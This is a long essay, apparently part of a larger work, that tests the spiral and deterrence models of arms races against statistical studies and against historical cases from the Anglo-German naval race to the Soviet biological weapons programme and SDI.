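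The correlation between arms races and war is the best statistical evidence against the idea that arming keeps rivals at peace. It is weaker evidence for the spiral model, since two states determined to fight over a province will also arm before going to war.

*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), a newer study of 161 countries over 75 years, points slightly the other way. It found that higher military spending did not raise the risk of conflict in the short run. Ten years after a 12 per cent increase in spending, the risk was about 2 per cent lower than average. Countries were in conflict in 26 per cent of the years studied, so this is a fall of roughly half a percentage point.

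Most of that fall was in civil wars, so it is weak evidence of how rival states behave. Benmelech and Monteiro found no significant effect on direct fighting between pairs of countries. They found one only when they included indirect conflict, such as support for the other country's enemies. An 11 per cent rise in a pair's joint spending was then associated with a 5.3 per cent lower risk of conflict ten years later, but this comparison covered just 61 conflicts.

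The two studies can both be right, because Gibler and colleagues looked at rivals racing each other, while Benmelech and Monteiro counted any increase by any country. The newer study's results are also harder to interpret because governments spend more when they see a war coming. Benmelech and Monteiro argue that this hides part of the calming effect, so the true effect may be larger. But other influences could exaggerate it. For example, a country that grows richer can afford a bigger army and is also less likely to have a civil war.

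### Wohlstetter's forecasts

In articles published in 1974, the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter used the US government's own forecasts to dispute the view that the United States was largely racing against itself. Many American scientists and officials held this view in the 1960s and 1970s. They thought the United States overestimated Soviet forces, built too much in response and so pushed Moscow to build more. The "missile gap" of about 1960, when Americans expected far more Soviet intercontinental missiles than there turned out to be, seemed to prove them right.

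He set out the evidence again in a 1976 essay that appears in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009). He collected 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the defence secretaries' annual statements to Congress between 1962 and 1972. Each prediction gave a high and a low figure. The midpoint was above the true number only twice, and the high figure reached the true number nine times.

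Some analysts accepted that the forecasts had been too low but said that they improved. Wohlstetter replied that these analysts were comparing total forces, including missiles that already existed when the forecast was made. Suppose a rival starts with no missiles and adds 100 a year, while a forecaster expects it to add 10. In the first year, the forecast total is a tenth of the real one. By the tenth year, the rival already has 900 missiles, so the forecast total is 910 out of 1,000, even though the forecaster still predicts only a tenth of the new missiles. When Wohlstetter counted only new silos for intercontinental missiles, the predictions averaged about a third of the actual number and got worse over time.

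A government can underestimate a rival and still react to it. Wohlstetter himself also conceded that overestimates need not cause a race, because a large enough threat can make a response look futile. His stronger evidence against the action–reaction account was that American spending on strategic forces had been falling while Soviet deployments rose. Richardson's equations allow this for a state that starts well above its balance point, as A does in the first year of both examples, but it hardly resembled the headlong race that critics of the Pentagon described.

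George Kistiakowsky, formerly President Eisenhower's science adviser, replied in The New York Review of Books that officials had usually exaggerated the Soviet threat. In his main example, the Pentagon in the 1960s mistook the Tallinn system, a network of Soviet air defences, for a shield against missiles, and used that threat to justify putting several independently aimed warheads on each American missile. Kistiakowsky admitted that American intelligence had significantly underestimated the Soviet missile build-up of the late 1960s. He could only guess at the cause of the build-up, but he thought the Cuban missile crisis and the growing number and accuracy of American warheads must have contributed. If so, Moscow was reacting partly to American improvements that a falling budget concealed.

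Evidence from the Soviet side supports part of this reply. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) examined the fear that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy American ones in their silos. Summarising the paper on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, he wrote that the United States had seriously overestimated what the Soviet missiles of the 1970s could do. Wohlstetter had counted launchers, whereas Podvig assessed their capabilities. The Americans seem to have expected too few missiles and then overestimated what they could do, so a government's record of counting a rival's weapons is a poor guide to how well it will judge a new technology.

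The argument continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank that favours modernising the American arsenal, complains that opponents of modernisation still rely on the action–reaction account because few people know the Cold War history.

### Why correlations cannot separate the models

Both models predict a build-up, so what the states wanted can't be inferred from a positive *k* or from a higher rate of war after arms races. Nioutsikos writes that research on the rivalry between Greece and Turkey has reached a stalemate because motives determine whether two simultaneous build-ups are an arms race, and motives are very hard to capture in data.

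The order of events is weak evidence that arms races cause wars, because a government that expects a war in three years will start arming now. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded to Sample by asking researchers to find out whether the connection between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. Toby Rider later tested what starts arms races in *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races*, and found them most likely where states were competing over something important and were uncertain about each other. One would expect wars under those conditions with or without an arms race.

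Benmelech and Monteiro tried to account roughly for intentions by separating democracies, which seldom start aggressive wars, from autocracies. A 12 per cent rise in spending was associated with a 3.6 per cent lower long-run risk of conflict in democracies and a 0.84 per cent higher risk in autocracies. This suggests that the purpose of a build-up matters. But many autocracies want only to survive, and the comparison does not show how a rival read the spending. Testing the deterrence model would also require records of restraint, and a flat budget does not show whether a government chose not to spend more or could not afford to.

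Most of these studies measure money, troops or numbers of weapons. Statistical work since 2020 does not appear to have produced a large dataset that codes technological advances separately. Benmelech and Monteiro, for example, use military budgets, which would not include a private company's spending on a new AI model.

Samuel Huntington argued in a 1958 essay (reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists, 1987) that races in the quantity of arms are more likely to end in war than races in their quality. Wohlstetter also thought that new technology had, on balance, made American nuclear forces cheaper, less vulnerable and easier to control, and he opposed general limits on innovation. If they were right, the figures from Sample and from Gibler and colleagues may overstate the danger of a technological race. But neither man considered a technology that could speed up its own development,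 as AI has begun to do.

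## Past leaps answered by building up

Speeches, memoranda and intelligence estimates sometimes record motives that statistics leave out, and enough of these documents survive from three technological leaps for historians to debate the motives involved. Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, the Soviet Union put the satellite Sputnik into orbit in 1957, and in 1964 American analysts discovered Soviet missile sites that some of them thought were a defence against missiles. In each case another state responded by building up.

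### HMS Dreadnought and the naval race

Dreadnought was faster than earlier battleships and carried ten heavy guns of one size instead of a mix of heavy and medium guns. It made every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that this eliminated Britain's existing advantage and gave Germany an opening. According to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016), contemporaries and historians have criticised Admiral John Fisher, then head of the Royal Navy, for throwing away that lead.

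Restraint would probably not have preserved that lead for long, because other navies were close behind. According to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*, Japan laid down the Satsuma in 1905, designed to carry twelve 12-inch guns, though a shortage of gun barrels forced a compromise. The United States began the South Carolina, with eight 12-inch guns, in December 1906.

Germany had started building a battle fleet well before Dreadnought. Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) traces the plan to the Navy Bills of 1898 and 1900 and their architect, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz. Tirpitz wanted two large warships for every three British ones, which would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. He reasoned that Britain would then have to accept Germany as an equal world power. After Dreadnought, Germany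 added the new types of ship to its existing programme, and the Navy Bill of 1906 set a rate of three large ships a year.

British planners had noticed the German programme and its purpose, but Bönker writes that until well after 1906, fear of war with France and Russia did more to shape what Britain built. The leap therefore had its largest effect on Germany, which was not its main target.

Britain then tried a little restraint. In July 1906 the new Liberal government of Henry Campbell-Bannerman dropped one of the four large armoured ships planned for that year. The cut was modest, since the navy was spending about £9.25 million that year on unfinished ships, according to the parliamentary debate in Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1906-7*. For the following year the government planned three large ships but made the third depend on the peace conference due to open at The Hague in June 1907, where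 it hoped to discuss limits on armaments. The MP Carlyon Bellairs complained that a third of the year's armoured tonnage now depended on the outcome, in a question recorded in Hansard (1907).

The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, answered in the Reichstag on 30 April 1907. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1907) reported that he accepted that the governments raising the subject meant well but said Germany had been unable to find a formula. At The Hague, the German delegate called the question not pressing. The French government regarded it as academic, according to Auckland Star's *The Hague Conference* (1907). In August the delegates passed by acclamation a resolution in favour of further study. Press Association's *Limiting Armaments* reported at the time that the British delegate, Sir Edward Fry, offered to send Britain's building programme each year to any power that would do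 the same. Britain eventually built the third ship.

Early in 1908 Germany raised its rate to four large ships a year for the next four years. Britain ordered only two for 1908–09.

Britain held back and Germany sped up, a sequence that fits the deterrence model only if Germany took the British cuts for weakness. Bönker's account gives older reasons for the acceleration. Tirpitz had been working methodically towards his ratio since 1898, with the emperor's support and much public enthusiasm. Britain also hadn't given up much. It remained the strongest naval power, and Bönker writes that it wanted an agreement so that it could keep a clear superiority at lower cost. In Kydd's game of reassurance, such a small first step is weak evidence of a state's good intentions.

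Jervis treated the Anglo-German naval rivalry as a spiral, and the events of 1909 fit his reading well. Many in Britain suspected that Germany was secretly building faster than its law allowed, while many in Germany feared an imminent British attack. The British government, which had previously asked for two ships, now asked Parliament for eight. According to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, it would have cancelled four of them if Germany had agreed to negotiate an end to the race. That April, Britain was willing to accept a 60 per cent lead, but Tirpitz would concede only four British ships to three German, a lead of 33 per cent, although his original plan had implied 50 per cent. By May 1910 Britain had laid down all eight ships.

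Tirpitz's aim is harder to explain with the spiral model. He meant the fleet to worry Britain, so British alarm was not simply a misunderstanding. But he also believed that Germany's future depended on Britain, and he designed the fleet for a defensive war. Glaser's mixed type, a state that is both greedy and insecure, describes this Germany better than either original model.

Historians still disagree about how much the race mattered. Scholars of German policy stress how serious the challenge was, whereas many historians of the Royal Navy now play it down and point to Britain's commitments around the world. If the naval historians are right, Britain would have built many of its ships anyway, and there is less of a spiral to explain. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that the wider arms race before 1914 was driven by the great powers' use of armed threats to deter and coerce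 one another.

The British build-up achieved its military purpose. When war came in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction and Germany had 26, a lead of 73 per cent and more than Britain had offered to settle for. Germany struggled to raise the money, and a growing number of German critics wanted to put the army first again. But losing the race did not make the German leadership feel safer or want less. Bönker concludes that the naval race did not cause the decision for war, but that its outcome contributed to panic among German elites about losing their place as a world power. He considers that panic a necessary condition for the risks Germany took in July 1914.

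### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957 with a version of the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Americans took the launch as proof that Soviet missiles could reach them. They were right about the technology, but they did not know how many missiles Moscow would build.

The table compares 1960 forecasts, which an analyst summarised in the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), with later figures from two State Department Office of the Historian documents, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) and a memorandum dated 6 September 1961.

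| Who estimated, and when | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch, 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

Even the lowest forecast from 1960 was at least twice the September figure, and the Air Force's was at least eight times as high. The September figure may itself have been too high. According to a table in *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study by the arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg, the Soviet Union only ever deployed four R-7 missiles.

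The forecasters had assumed that a government able to build such a missile would build it in quantity. By September they had good intelligence on more than half of the areas where they thought deployment most likely. They concluded that Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to field only a few of the first missiles and wait for a smaller one, because the first was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy on a large scale. The Soviet Union had put its effort into shorter-range missiles instead, and now had 250 to 300 launchers for these, mostly within range of Europe. The Air Force still dissented. It relied on the assumption that had just failed, arguing that the first missile's early availability and good test record meant the Soviet Union must have deployed it in substantial numbers.

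The American build-up began before anyone had settled the numbers. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in December 1966, describes how Sputnik sped up research on Nike-Zeus, a defence against missiles. The Army spent $12.2 million on it in the three budget years before the launch, and $237 million in the 1959 budget year alone. But when the Army proposed deploying a system costing $13 billion to $14 billion, President Eisenhower insisted on testing it before any production.

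The number of offensive missiles grew much faster. The Russian specialists Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general, give the figures in a chapter of *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason 2016). In January 1961 President Kennedy inherited 12 ICBMs and two submarines with 16 missiles each. By late 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles, nearly forty times the 1961 total. Most of this growth came after the September estimate had removed the original reason for it. Leitenberg writes that in the early 1960s the United States already had ten times as many strategic missiles and bombers as the Soviet Union.

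Americans had therefore badly exaggerated the threat, but they were right that Soviet leaders wanted to exploit it. In November 1958 Nikita Khrushchev demanded that the United States, Britain and France withdraw their forces from West Berlin within six months. He let the deadline pass, then set another in June 1961. Throughout, he encouraged the belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. The September estimate noted that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated" an image of great ICBM strength.

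This behaviour fits the deterrence model in one respect, since Khrushchev hoped to gain from an opponent who felt weak. But no American concession had emboldened him. He knew he was behind and relied on the Americans not knowing it. Each inflated American forecast that reached the newspapers made his bluff more believable. Arguing for missiles on the basis of an imaginary Soviet lead may therefore have encouraged the pressure that the missiles were meant to resist.

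Eisenhower could have exposed Khrushchev's bluff sooner. According to a Cold War history on the Weapons and Warfare site, he knew from U-2 spy planes and other intelligence that Khrushchev was lying, but he kept the evidence secret, and his critics did not believe his reassurances. The Air Force's intelligence chief had predicted that the Soviets would have 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963.

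Khrushchev dropped his second deadline on 17 October 1961. Four days later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States was well ahead. The speech came too late to have caused the retreat, though American strength may have contributed to it. The Berlin Wall, which East Germany had begun to build in August, had also stopped the flight of refugees that weakened the regime there and made the city so urgent for Khrushchev.

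The build-up gave Moscow good reason to be afraid, whatever it did for Berlin. Arbatov and Dvorkin describe the American war plan adopted in December 1961, whose first option was a strike on Soviet missile sites, bomber airfields and submarine pens. They argue that the Pentagon's plans envisaged a first strike, despite its public statements about retaliation. The missile gap was real, but it favored the United States. The Soviet Union then had 20 to 30 first-generation ICBMs that took hours to prepare, and it had no radar to warn of incoming missiles until 1971.

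Soviet forces then grew quickly, from about 100 missiles in silos in 1964 to about 800 in 1967. Fear of the American lead is an obvious explanation, and Arbatov and Dvorkin write that Moscow spent these years trying to catch up after each American jump forward. Fear cannot be the whole explanation if the September 1961 estimate was right that Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as they could get them. However, the agencies that inferred this had just misjudged the size of the Soviet force, and their estimate does not show what Moscow would have built against a smaller American programme.

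### The Tallinn line and multiple warheads

In 1964, an American satellite photograph revealed the air defences that Kistiakowsky cited as an exaggerated threat. It showed a missile site under construction near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia. The Soviet Union was also building a missile defence around Moscow, which the Americans called Galosh, and some analysts suspected that the Tallinn site belonged to a second, much larger one. The missiles were anti-aircraft S-200s, according to Alert 5's *How the S-200 lead Americans to arm ICBMs with MIRV warheads* (2019), a short blog item.

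The agencies were still arguing two years later, when McNamara summarised both sides for President Johnson. By then they had identified at least 22 complexes, most with three launch sites, in a line across the country's north-western approaches and at a few other places. The layout, equipment and radars all pointed to a defence against high-flying bombers. But such a system would be useless against bombers that came in low, as the American B-52 could, and some analysts doubted that Moscow would spend so much on it. The agencies also knew very little about the interceptor missile.

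The best clue to the launch sites' purpose was their radar. It was too limited to track incoming warheads well, so the sites would have had to rely on the large early-warning radars, and many were poorly placed to do so. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2004) counts nearly 30 working complexes in 1968, only six of them close enough to those radars for a possible role in missile defence.

McNamara acknowledged that nobody could say how far the Soviet effort would go, but advised planning on the assumption that the Soviet Union would have some missile defence around its major cities by the early 1970s. His remedy included missiles with several warheads each (MIRVs), because a defence that could stop a few warheads would run out of interceptors against many. He wanted three warheads on each Minuteman III, a new land-based missile. Poseidon, the Navy's new submarine missile, would carry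 ten or more.

The Pentagon was interested in MIRVs before it detected the Tallinn line. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told Congress in 1968 that planners first wanted them in 1961–62, when they found that they had more targets than Minuteman missiles. Putting several warheads on each missile would let them cover all the targets. Leitenberg shows that the main decisions to develop MIRVs for both services came in the autumn of 1964, when the United States was only beginning to detect the Tallinn line.

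Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, went further in 1969 and told senators that MIRVs had nothing to do with Galosh. His testimony calls for some caution, because an official who wanted to keep MIRVs had reason to deny any link to a Soviet defence that negotiators might soon bargain away. Fear of Soviet defences had also influenced American missile design since before Tallinn. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* reports that the Air Force's work on decoys and similar devices accelerated in 1961 alongside new estimates of what Soviet defences could do.

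McNamara also used MIRVs to oppose the military chiefs' push for an American missile defence and the Air Force's request for more missiles. He could point to MIRVs as evidence that any defence could be overwhelmed, and as a way to add warheads without adding launchers. In the same 1966 memorandum he warned that an American missile defence would force the Soviet Union to enlarge its offensive forces and leave the United States no better off. That warning clearly states the spiral model, but McNamara, who was in charge of the build-up, did not apply it to MIRVs. Arbatov and Dvorkin write that the few officials who knew of the decision thought of it as a purely technical step.

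#### Did the programme have its own momentum?

In a 1972 study, Herbert York, a physicist and former Pentagon research director, traced MIRVs to several separate lines of technology, including a rocket stage for placing several satellites in different orbits. He concluded that a decision to stop development would probably have failed because engineers would have found another route, and that MIRVs would have appeared at the start of the 1970s anyway.

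Leitenberg objects that York conflates developing a weapon with deploying it. By the early 1960s, the Soviet Union could release a second vehicle from an orbiting spacecraft, as its Venus probes showed, but this ability did not lead it to build MIRVs then. American officials had asked for multiple warheads because they wanted to hit more targets. In Leitenberg's view, technology made MIRVs possible, but people chose to build them for their own reasons.

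The record suggests that the momentum behind MIRVs did not come from the armed services. In another chapter of the book edited by Krepon and colleagues, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long describe how Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, disliked exchanging one large warhead for several small ones. The Air Force accepted MIRVs only after it had failed to win more missiles and civilian officials had agreed to pay for a big new warhead as well. Many naval officers feared that Poseidon would take money from their ships. Green and Long attribute American choices mainly to international politics, especially the belief that allies and rivals would respond to the perceived nuclear balance. But most of their evidence comes from the Nixon, Ford and Carter years, so it is better at explaining why later governments improved MIRVs than at explaining the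 decisions of 1964.

The programme does seem to have gained momentum later. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to strict limits on missile defences, which removed the public case for MIRVs, but the United States kept deploying them. The physicist Richard Garwin, quoted by Leitenberg, recalled that officials did not seriously consider giving them up. They argued that the Soviet Union would never accept a ban on something that only the Americans had tested. So the Tallinn line made MIRVs easier to justify and may have hastened them, but the United States would very probably have built them without it.

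#### Moscow's response

The Soviet Union began flight tests of its own MIRVs in late 1972 and deployed them from about 1975, some five years after the United States. By 1978 MIRVs had raised the American total from about 5,000 strategic warheads to almost 10,000. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more. The heaviest, which NATO called the SS-18, eventually carried ten warheads, each much more powerful than the three on a Minuteman III.

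Arbatov and Dvorkin rank the wish not to fall behind first among the Soviet motives, but they also describe something close to a domestic arms race. Two design bureaus, each with patrons high in the leadership, competed to build the lighter of the new missiles. The government had planned to compare the designs and choose one, but it postponed the choice until after flight tests and then deployed both. The leadership also wanted as many warheads as possible, and it overrode military experts who had warned that a missile with many warheads makes a tempting target.

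This account gives little evidence that Soviet planners hoped to exploit American restraint or thought deeply about American fears. They planned for a war in which they would do as much damage as possible, and according to Arbatov and Dvorkin, nobody at the top could safely suggest that the ability to destroy American missiles might make war more likely. The Soviet Union also adopted procedures for firing its missiles on warning of an attack, before any incoming missiles had landed, which raised the danger that a false alarm would start a war.

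The Soviet missiles in turn frightened the Americans. Podvig writes that alarm about a "window of vulnerability" in the late 1970s opened the way for two new American missiles, the MX and the Trident II, and eventually for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. McNamara had supported MIRVs partly to show that missile defence was pointless, but within twenty years fear of Soviet MIRVs had helped to revive it.

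### What the rivals wanted and what building changed

Both sides in the naval race faced a build-up, so the four questions from the first section apply to each. This is one reason historians can cite the race for either model.

| | Britain, facing the German fleet | Germany, facing the British programme of 1909 | Soviet Union, facing American missiles after 1957 | Soviet Union, facing American MIRVs |
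| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What did it want? | To keep its naval lead and protect its empire. | Leverage over Britain, and some security. | Western withdrawal from Berlin, partly to protect East Germany. | At least parity. |
| Did build-up raise its fear and effort? | Yes. It went from two ships to eight in a year. | It raised fear, but money limited the effort. | Probably both, though it may already have planned a large force. | Yes, though rival design bureaus added to the effort. |
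| Did restraint calm it or invite more? | Germany offered none. | It sped up after the British cuts, but on a plan that was already ten years old. | It pressed on while Eisenhower held back missile defence, but a bluff explains this better. | The United States offered no restraint on MIRVs. |
| Do the records show fear or a sense of opportunity? | Fear of secret German building. | Both. | Opportunity over Berlin, though the small missile force suggests caution. | Mostly a fear of falling behind. |

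The deterrence model is most accurate about what the rivals wanted. Tirpitz and Khrushchev both hoped to gain from another country's fear, and a government that assumed they wanted only to be left alone would have been wrong. The model's claim that restraint emboldened them is weaker. Neither man needed a concession to start, and neither case involved enough restraint to show what a serious offer would have done.

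The spiral model better explains what followed. Britain kept its lead at sea and the United States gained an enormous one in missiles, so building up denied their rivals what they wanted. But the rivals were not content with less; German leaders grew more desperate, and the Soviet Union set out to catch up. The United States lost its advantage in MIRVs because the Soviet Union copied the weapon within a few years and put it on bigger missiles.

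A build-up also served a state better when its rival could not easily match it. Germany could not afford to keep up with Britain, and observers in both countries saw early on that Germany had lost. The Soviet Union could match American warheads, though at great cost to its economy, so there was no comparable point at which the United States had won.

Reversing a build-up proved harder than starting one. The American missile force kept growing after the September 1961 estimate, and in November 1964 McNamara capped Minuteman at 1,000 missiles, though the Air Force had asked for 200 more. Of the three build-ups, only the British programme of 1909 came with an offer to undo part of it. Britain would have cancelled four ships in return for negotiations, but Germany did not take up the offer in time, and Britain built all four.

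## Past leaps where restraint was tried or proposed

Build-ups cannot show whether the deterrence model is right about restraint, so the evidence has to come from cases where a government held back or seriously considered doing so. American scientists advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped making a missile treaty depend on limits to American missile defence. Restraint on the hydrogen bomb was only proposed, so any account of its effect is conjecture.

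### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–55

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, much earlier than the United States had expected. Some American officials and physicists wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". It would use an atomic explosion to ignite a far larger reaction in deuterium, a form of hydrogen. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for an effort comparable to the one that had produced the atomic bomb.

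The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, about the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. None of the eight members present supported such an effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional American commitment not to build the weapon. They hoped this example would help limit war and argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from developing its own.

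The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed conditional restraint. The president would declare the weapon wrong on ethical grounds and invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. Fermi and Rabi thought that the United States would very probably detect another country's test even without inspectors, and that its atomic bombs were enough for retaliation if a country broke the pledge.

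All eight members relied on the atomic stockpile. In the same report, they urged the commission to step up work on battlefield atomic weapons and to study how to produce more bomb material. Moscow would have seen the United States give up one weapon while improving another, which is weak evidence of peaceful intentions.

Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, talked to Oppenheimer and his fellow committee member James Conant but could not see why Stalin would follow the American example. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for hoping that he would. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it would be intolerable if only the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb, and that the United States could not prevent this by abstaining. On 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute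 meeting, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. His advisers nodded, and he decided to go ahead.

Nobody presented the Fermi–Rabi idea to Truman. His advisers had left out an option, as had the British officers who compared plans for railways near the Persian border in 1903. Bundy thought the idea could have become a ban on thermonuclear tests. Theoretical research could have continued, but neither side could have been sure that a design worked without testing it. The methods that had just detected the Soviet atomic test could have monitored the ban without inspectors on Soviet soil. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have agreed, but he objected that nobody had explored the idea.

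The United States could probably have waited safely before developing a hydrogen bomb. Herbert York compared the two sides' tests and concluded that it could have done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still caught up, with a vastly superior atomic stockpile protecting it in the meantime. That Soviet test came in August 1953, nine months after the first American one. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) puts its yield at almost half a megaton, about 20 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. But its design was less advanced than the American one. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) puts the gap between tests of corresponding designs at three years, which strengthens York's case. Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought that an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have severely damaged, politically, any president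 who had abstained.

#### How Stalin might have read restraint

Soviet work had begun well before Truman's decision. *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996) quotes a September 1945 memorandum in which the physicist Yakov Frenkel suggested using atomic bombs to fuse light elements. sakharov.space's *Cold War. Hydrogen Bomb* dates the first dedicated group, under Igor Tamm, to June 1948. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, by the historian David Holloway, reports that intelligence about American research had prompted the initial Soviet interest. The United States had not committed to building the weapon at that time.

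Truman's decision made the Soviet government hurry. Goncharov reports that within four days the committee in charge of the Soviet bomb discussed how to ensure progress on a thermonuclear design, and that the government ordered the development work on 26 February 1950. Holloway finds that the American tests of 1952 and 1954 added to the urgency. This fits the spiral model, although the American decision changed only the pace of a programme that already existed.

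Andrei Sakharov worked in Tamm's group and devised the Soviet bomb tested in 1953. In a passage reproduced on EncycloSearch, he wrote that the Soviet Union would have taken any American decision to give up such a weapon, temporarily or permanently, as "a clever feint" or as stupidity, and would have continued its own work in either case.

Sakharov expected Soviet leaders to build the hydrogen bomb whether they took American restraint for stupidity or for a feint. Only the first case supports the deterrence model, which predicts that leaders who think their rival is stupid will see an opportunity. Leaders who suspect a feint build because they fear a trap and restraint has failed to reassure them. Even if Sakharov was right, his testimony does not show which motive would have prevailed.

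Sakharov had some claim to know, since Lavrenti Beria, who ran the bomb project for Stalin, personally sent him an offer to transfer to the secret weapons laboratory in early 1949, according to sakharov.space. He also had little reason to flatter American advocates of the bomb, because he strongly disagreed with the most prominent of them, Edward Teller, about atmospheric testing and missile defence. But he was a physicist in his twenties at the time, with no part in Stalin's decisions, and he was writing decades later about something that never happened.

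The Independent's review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* recounts a former KGB officer's testimony that Beria suspected the wartime intelligence on the American atomic project might be a trick to make Moscow waste resources. Given that suspicion, he would probably also have doubted reports that the Americans had abandoned the project. Holloway doubts that Stalin would have reciprocated American restraint, according to a notice of the book in Amok Dispatch.

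His judgement is not entirely independent of Sakharov's, since he told the Nuclear Museum that he had met Sakharov and other Soviet bomb scientists while working on the subject. The book calls its analysis of Stalin's nuclear policy inevitably incomplete and provisional, a passage Conquest quotes in *The Project*. Two years after the book was published, the archive holding the papers of the top Soviet policy-making bodies was still closed to foreign scholars.

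The memoir is therefore reasonable evidence that unilateral American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet programme, especially as it was already under way, but poor evidence that restraint would have made Stalin bolder. It hardly bears on the Fermi–Rabi proposal, because Sakharov was writing about an American renunciation that Moscow would have had to take on trust, whereas a test would have exposed a feint under the proposal. However, the Soviet Union would have needed its own means of detecting the test, and research before it would have stayed hidden.

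### Biological weapons, 1969–92

In November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union then vastly expanded its own programme in secret, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

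The Soviet biological weapons program looks like the clearest case of a state exploiting restraint. Soviet leaders signed the ban on these weapons, broke it when they had little risk of being caught, and hid the violation for a long time. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal documents in which the top leadership debated the cover-up as American and British protests arrived. The Kremlin kept rebuffing those protests even after a leading Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989.

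Soviet leaders could exploit American restraint only if they believed it was real, and American intelligence gave them reason to doubt it. Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence, was secretly working for the FBI and the CIA. According to *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000), the United States used him and other channels to give Moscow false information that an American biological weapons programme was continuing in secret. Garthoff asked whether the United States had been too clever in this deception. A generation earlier, Beria had feared that the West was feeding Moscow false weapons intelligence.

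Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas examined the effect of the deception in their history of the Soviet programme. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they concluded that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same. They added that the deception may have led to the massive expansion of the anthrax programme.

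If they are right, this part of the programme was a spiral in which one side had stopped arming but convinced the other that it had not. But the explanation fits anthrax much better than the many other diseases in the programme. The Soviet effort was also decades old when Nixon made his announcement, and it already had its own laboratories and officials with careers to protect. Some of those officials may have welcomed the false reports as a reason to do what they already wanted.

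Soviet public statements do not reliably show what the leaders believed. *Russian Disinformation Campaigns re Biological Weapons in the Putin Era*, from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, describes a nearly continuous Soviet campaign from 1949 to 1988 that falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons. The officials who invented these attacks knew they had not happened, but they could still have believed a secret report from one of their own generals. To find out whether they did, historians would need Soviet military records from the early 1970s, which Russia has kept closed.

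Even without Polyakov, Moscow would have found the American renunciation hard to verify. A plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can grow them for weapons, and defensive research requires handling the germs an attacker would use. Nixon had also given up fairly little, since the United States kept its nuclear weapons, so a sceptic in Moscow could dismiss the renunciation.

Even if the exploitation reading is right, it fits only part of the deterrence model. In Van Evera's version, an emboldened state puts pressure on others. A secret arsenal could have given the Soviet Union an advantage in a war, but the Soviet Union could not have used it to pressure anyone.

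### The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983–87

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to find ways of destroying Soviet missiles in flight, including from space. Although nobody yet had such a defence, Soviet leaders accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate after a first strike. They were also expecting new American missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet targets at very short notice, including the Pershing II, which Gorbachev later described as "a gun pressed to our temple".

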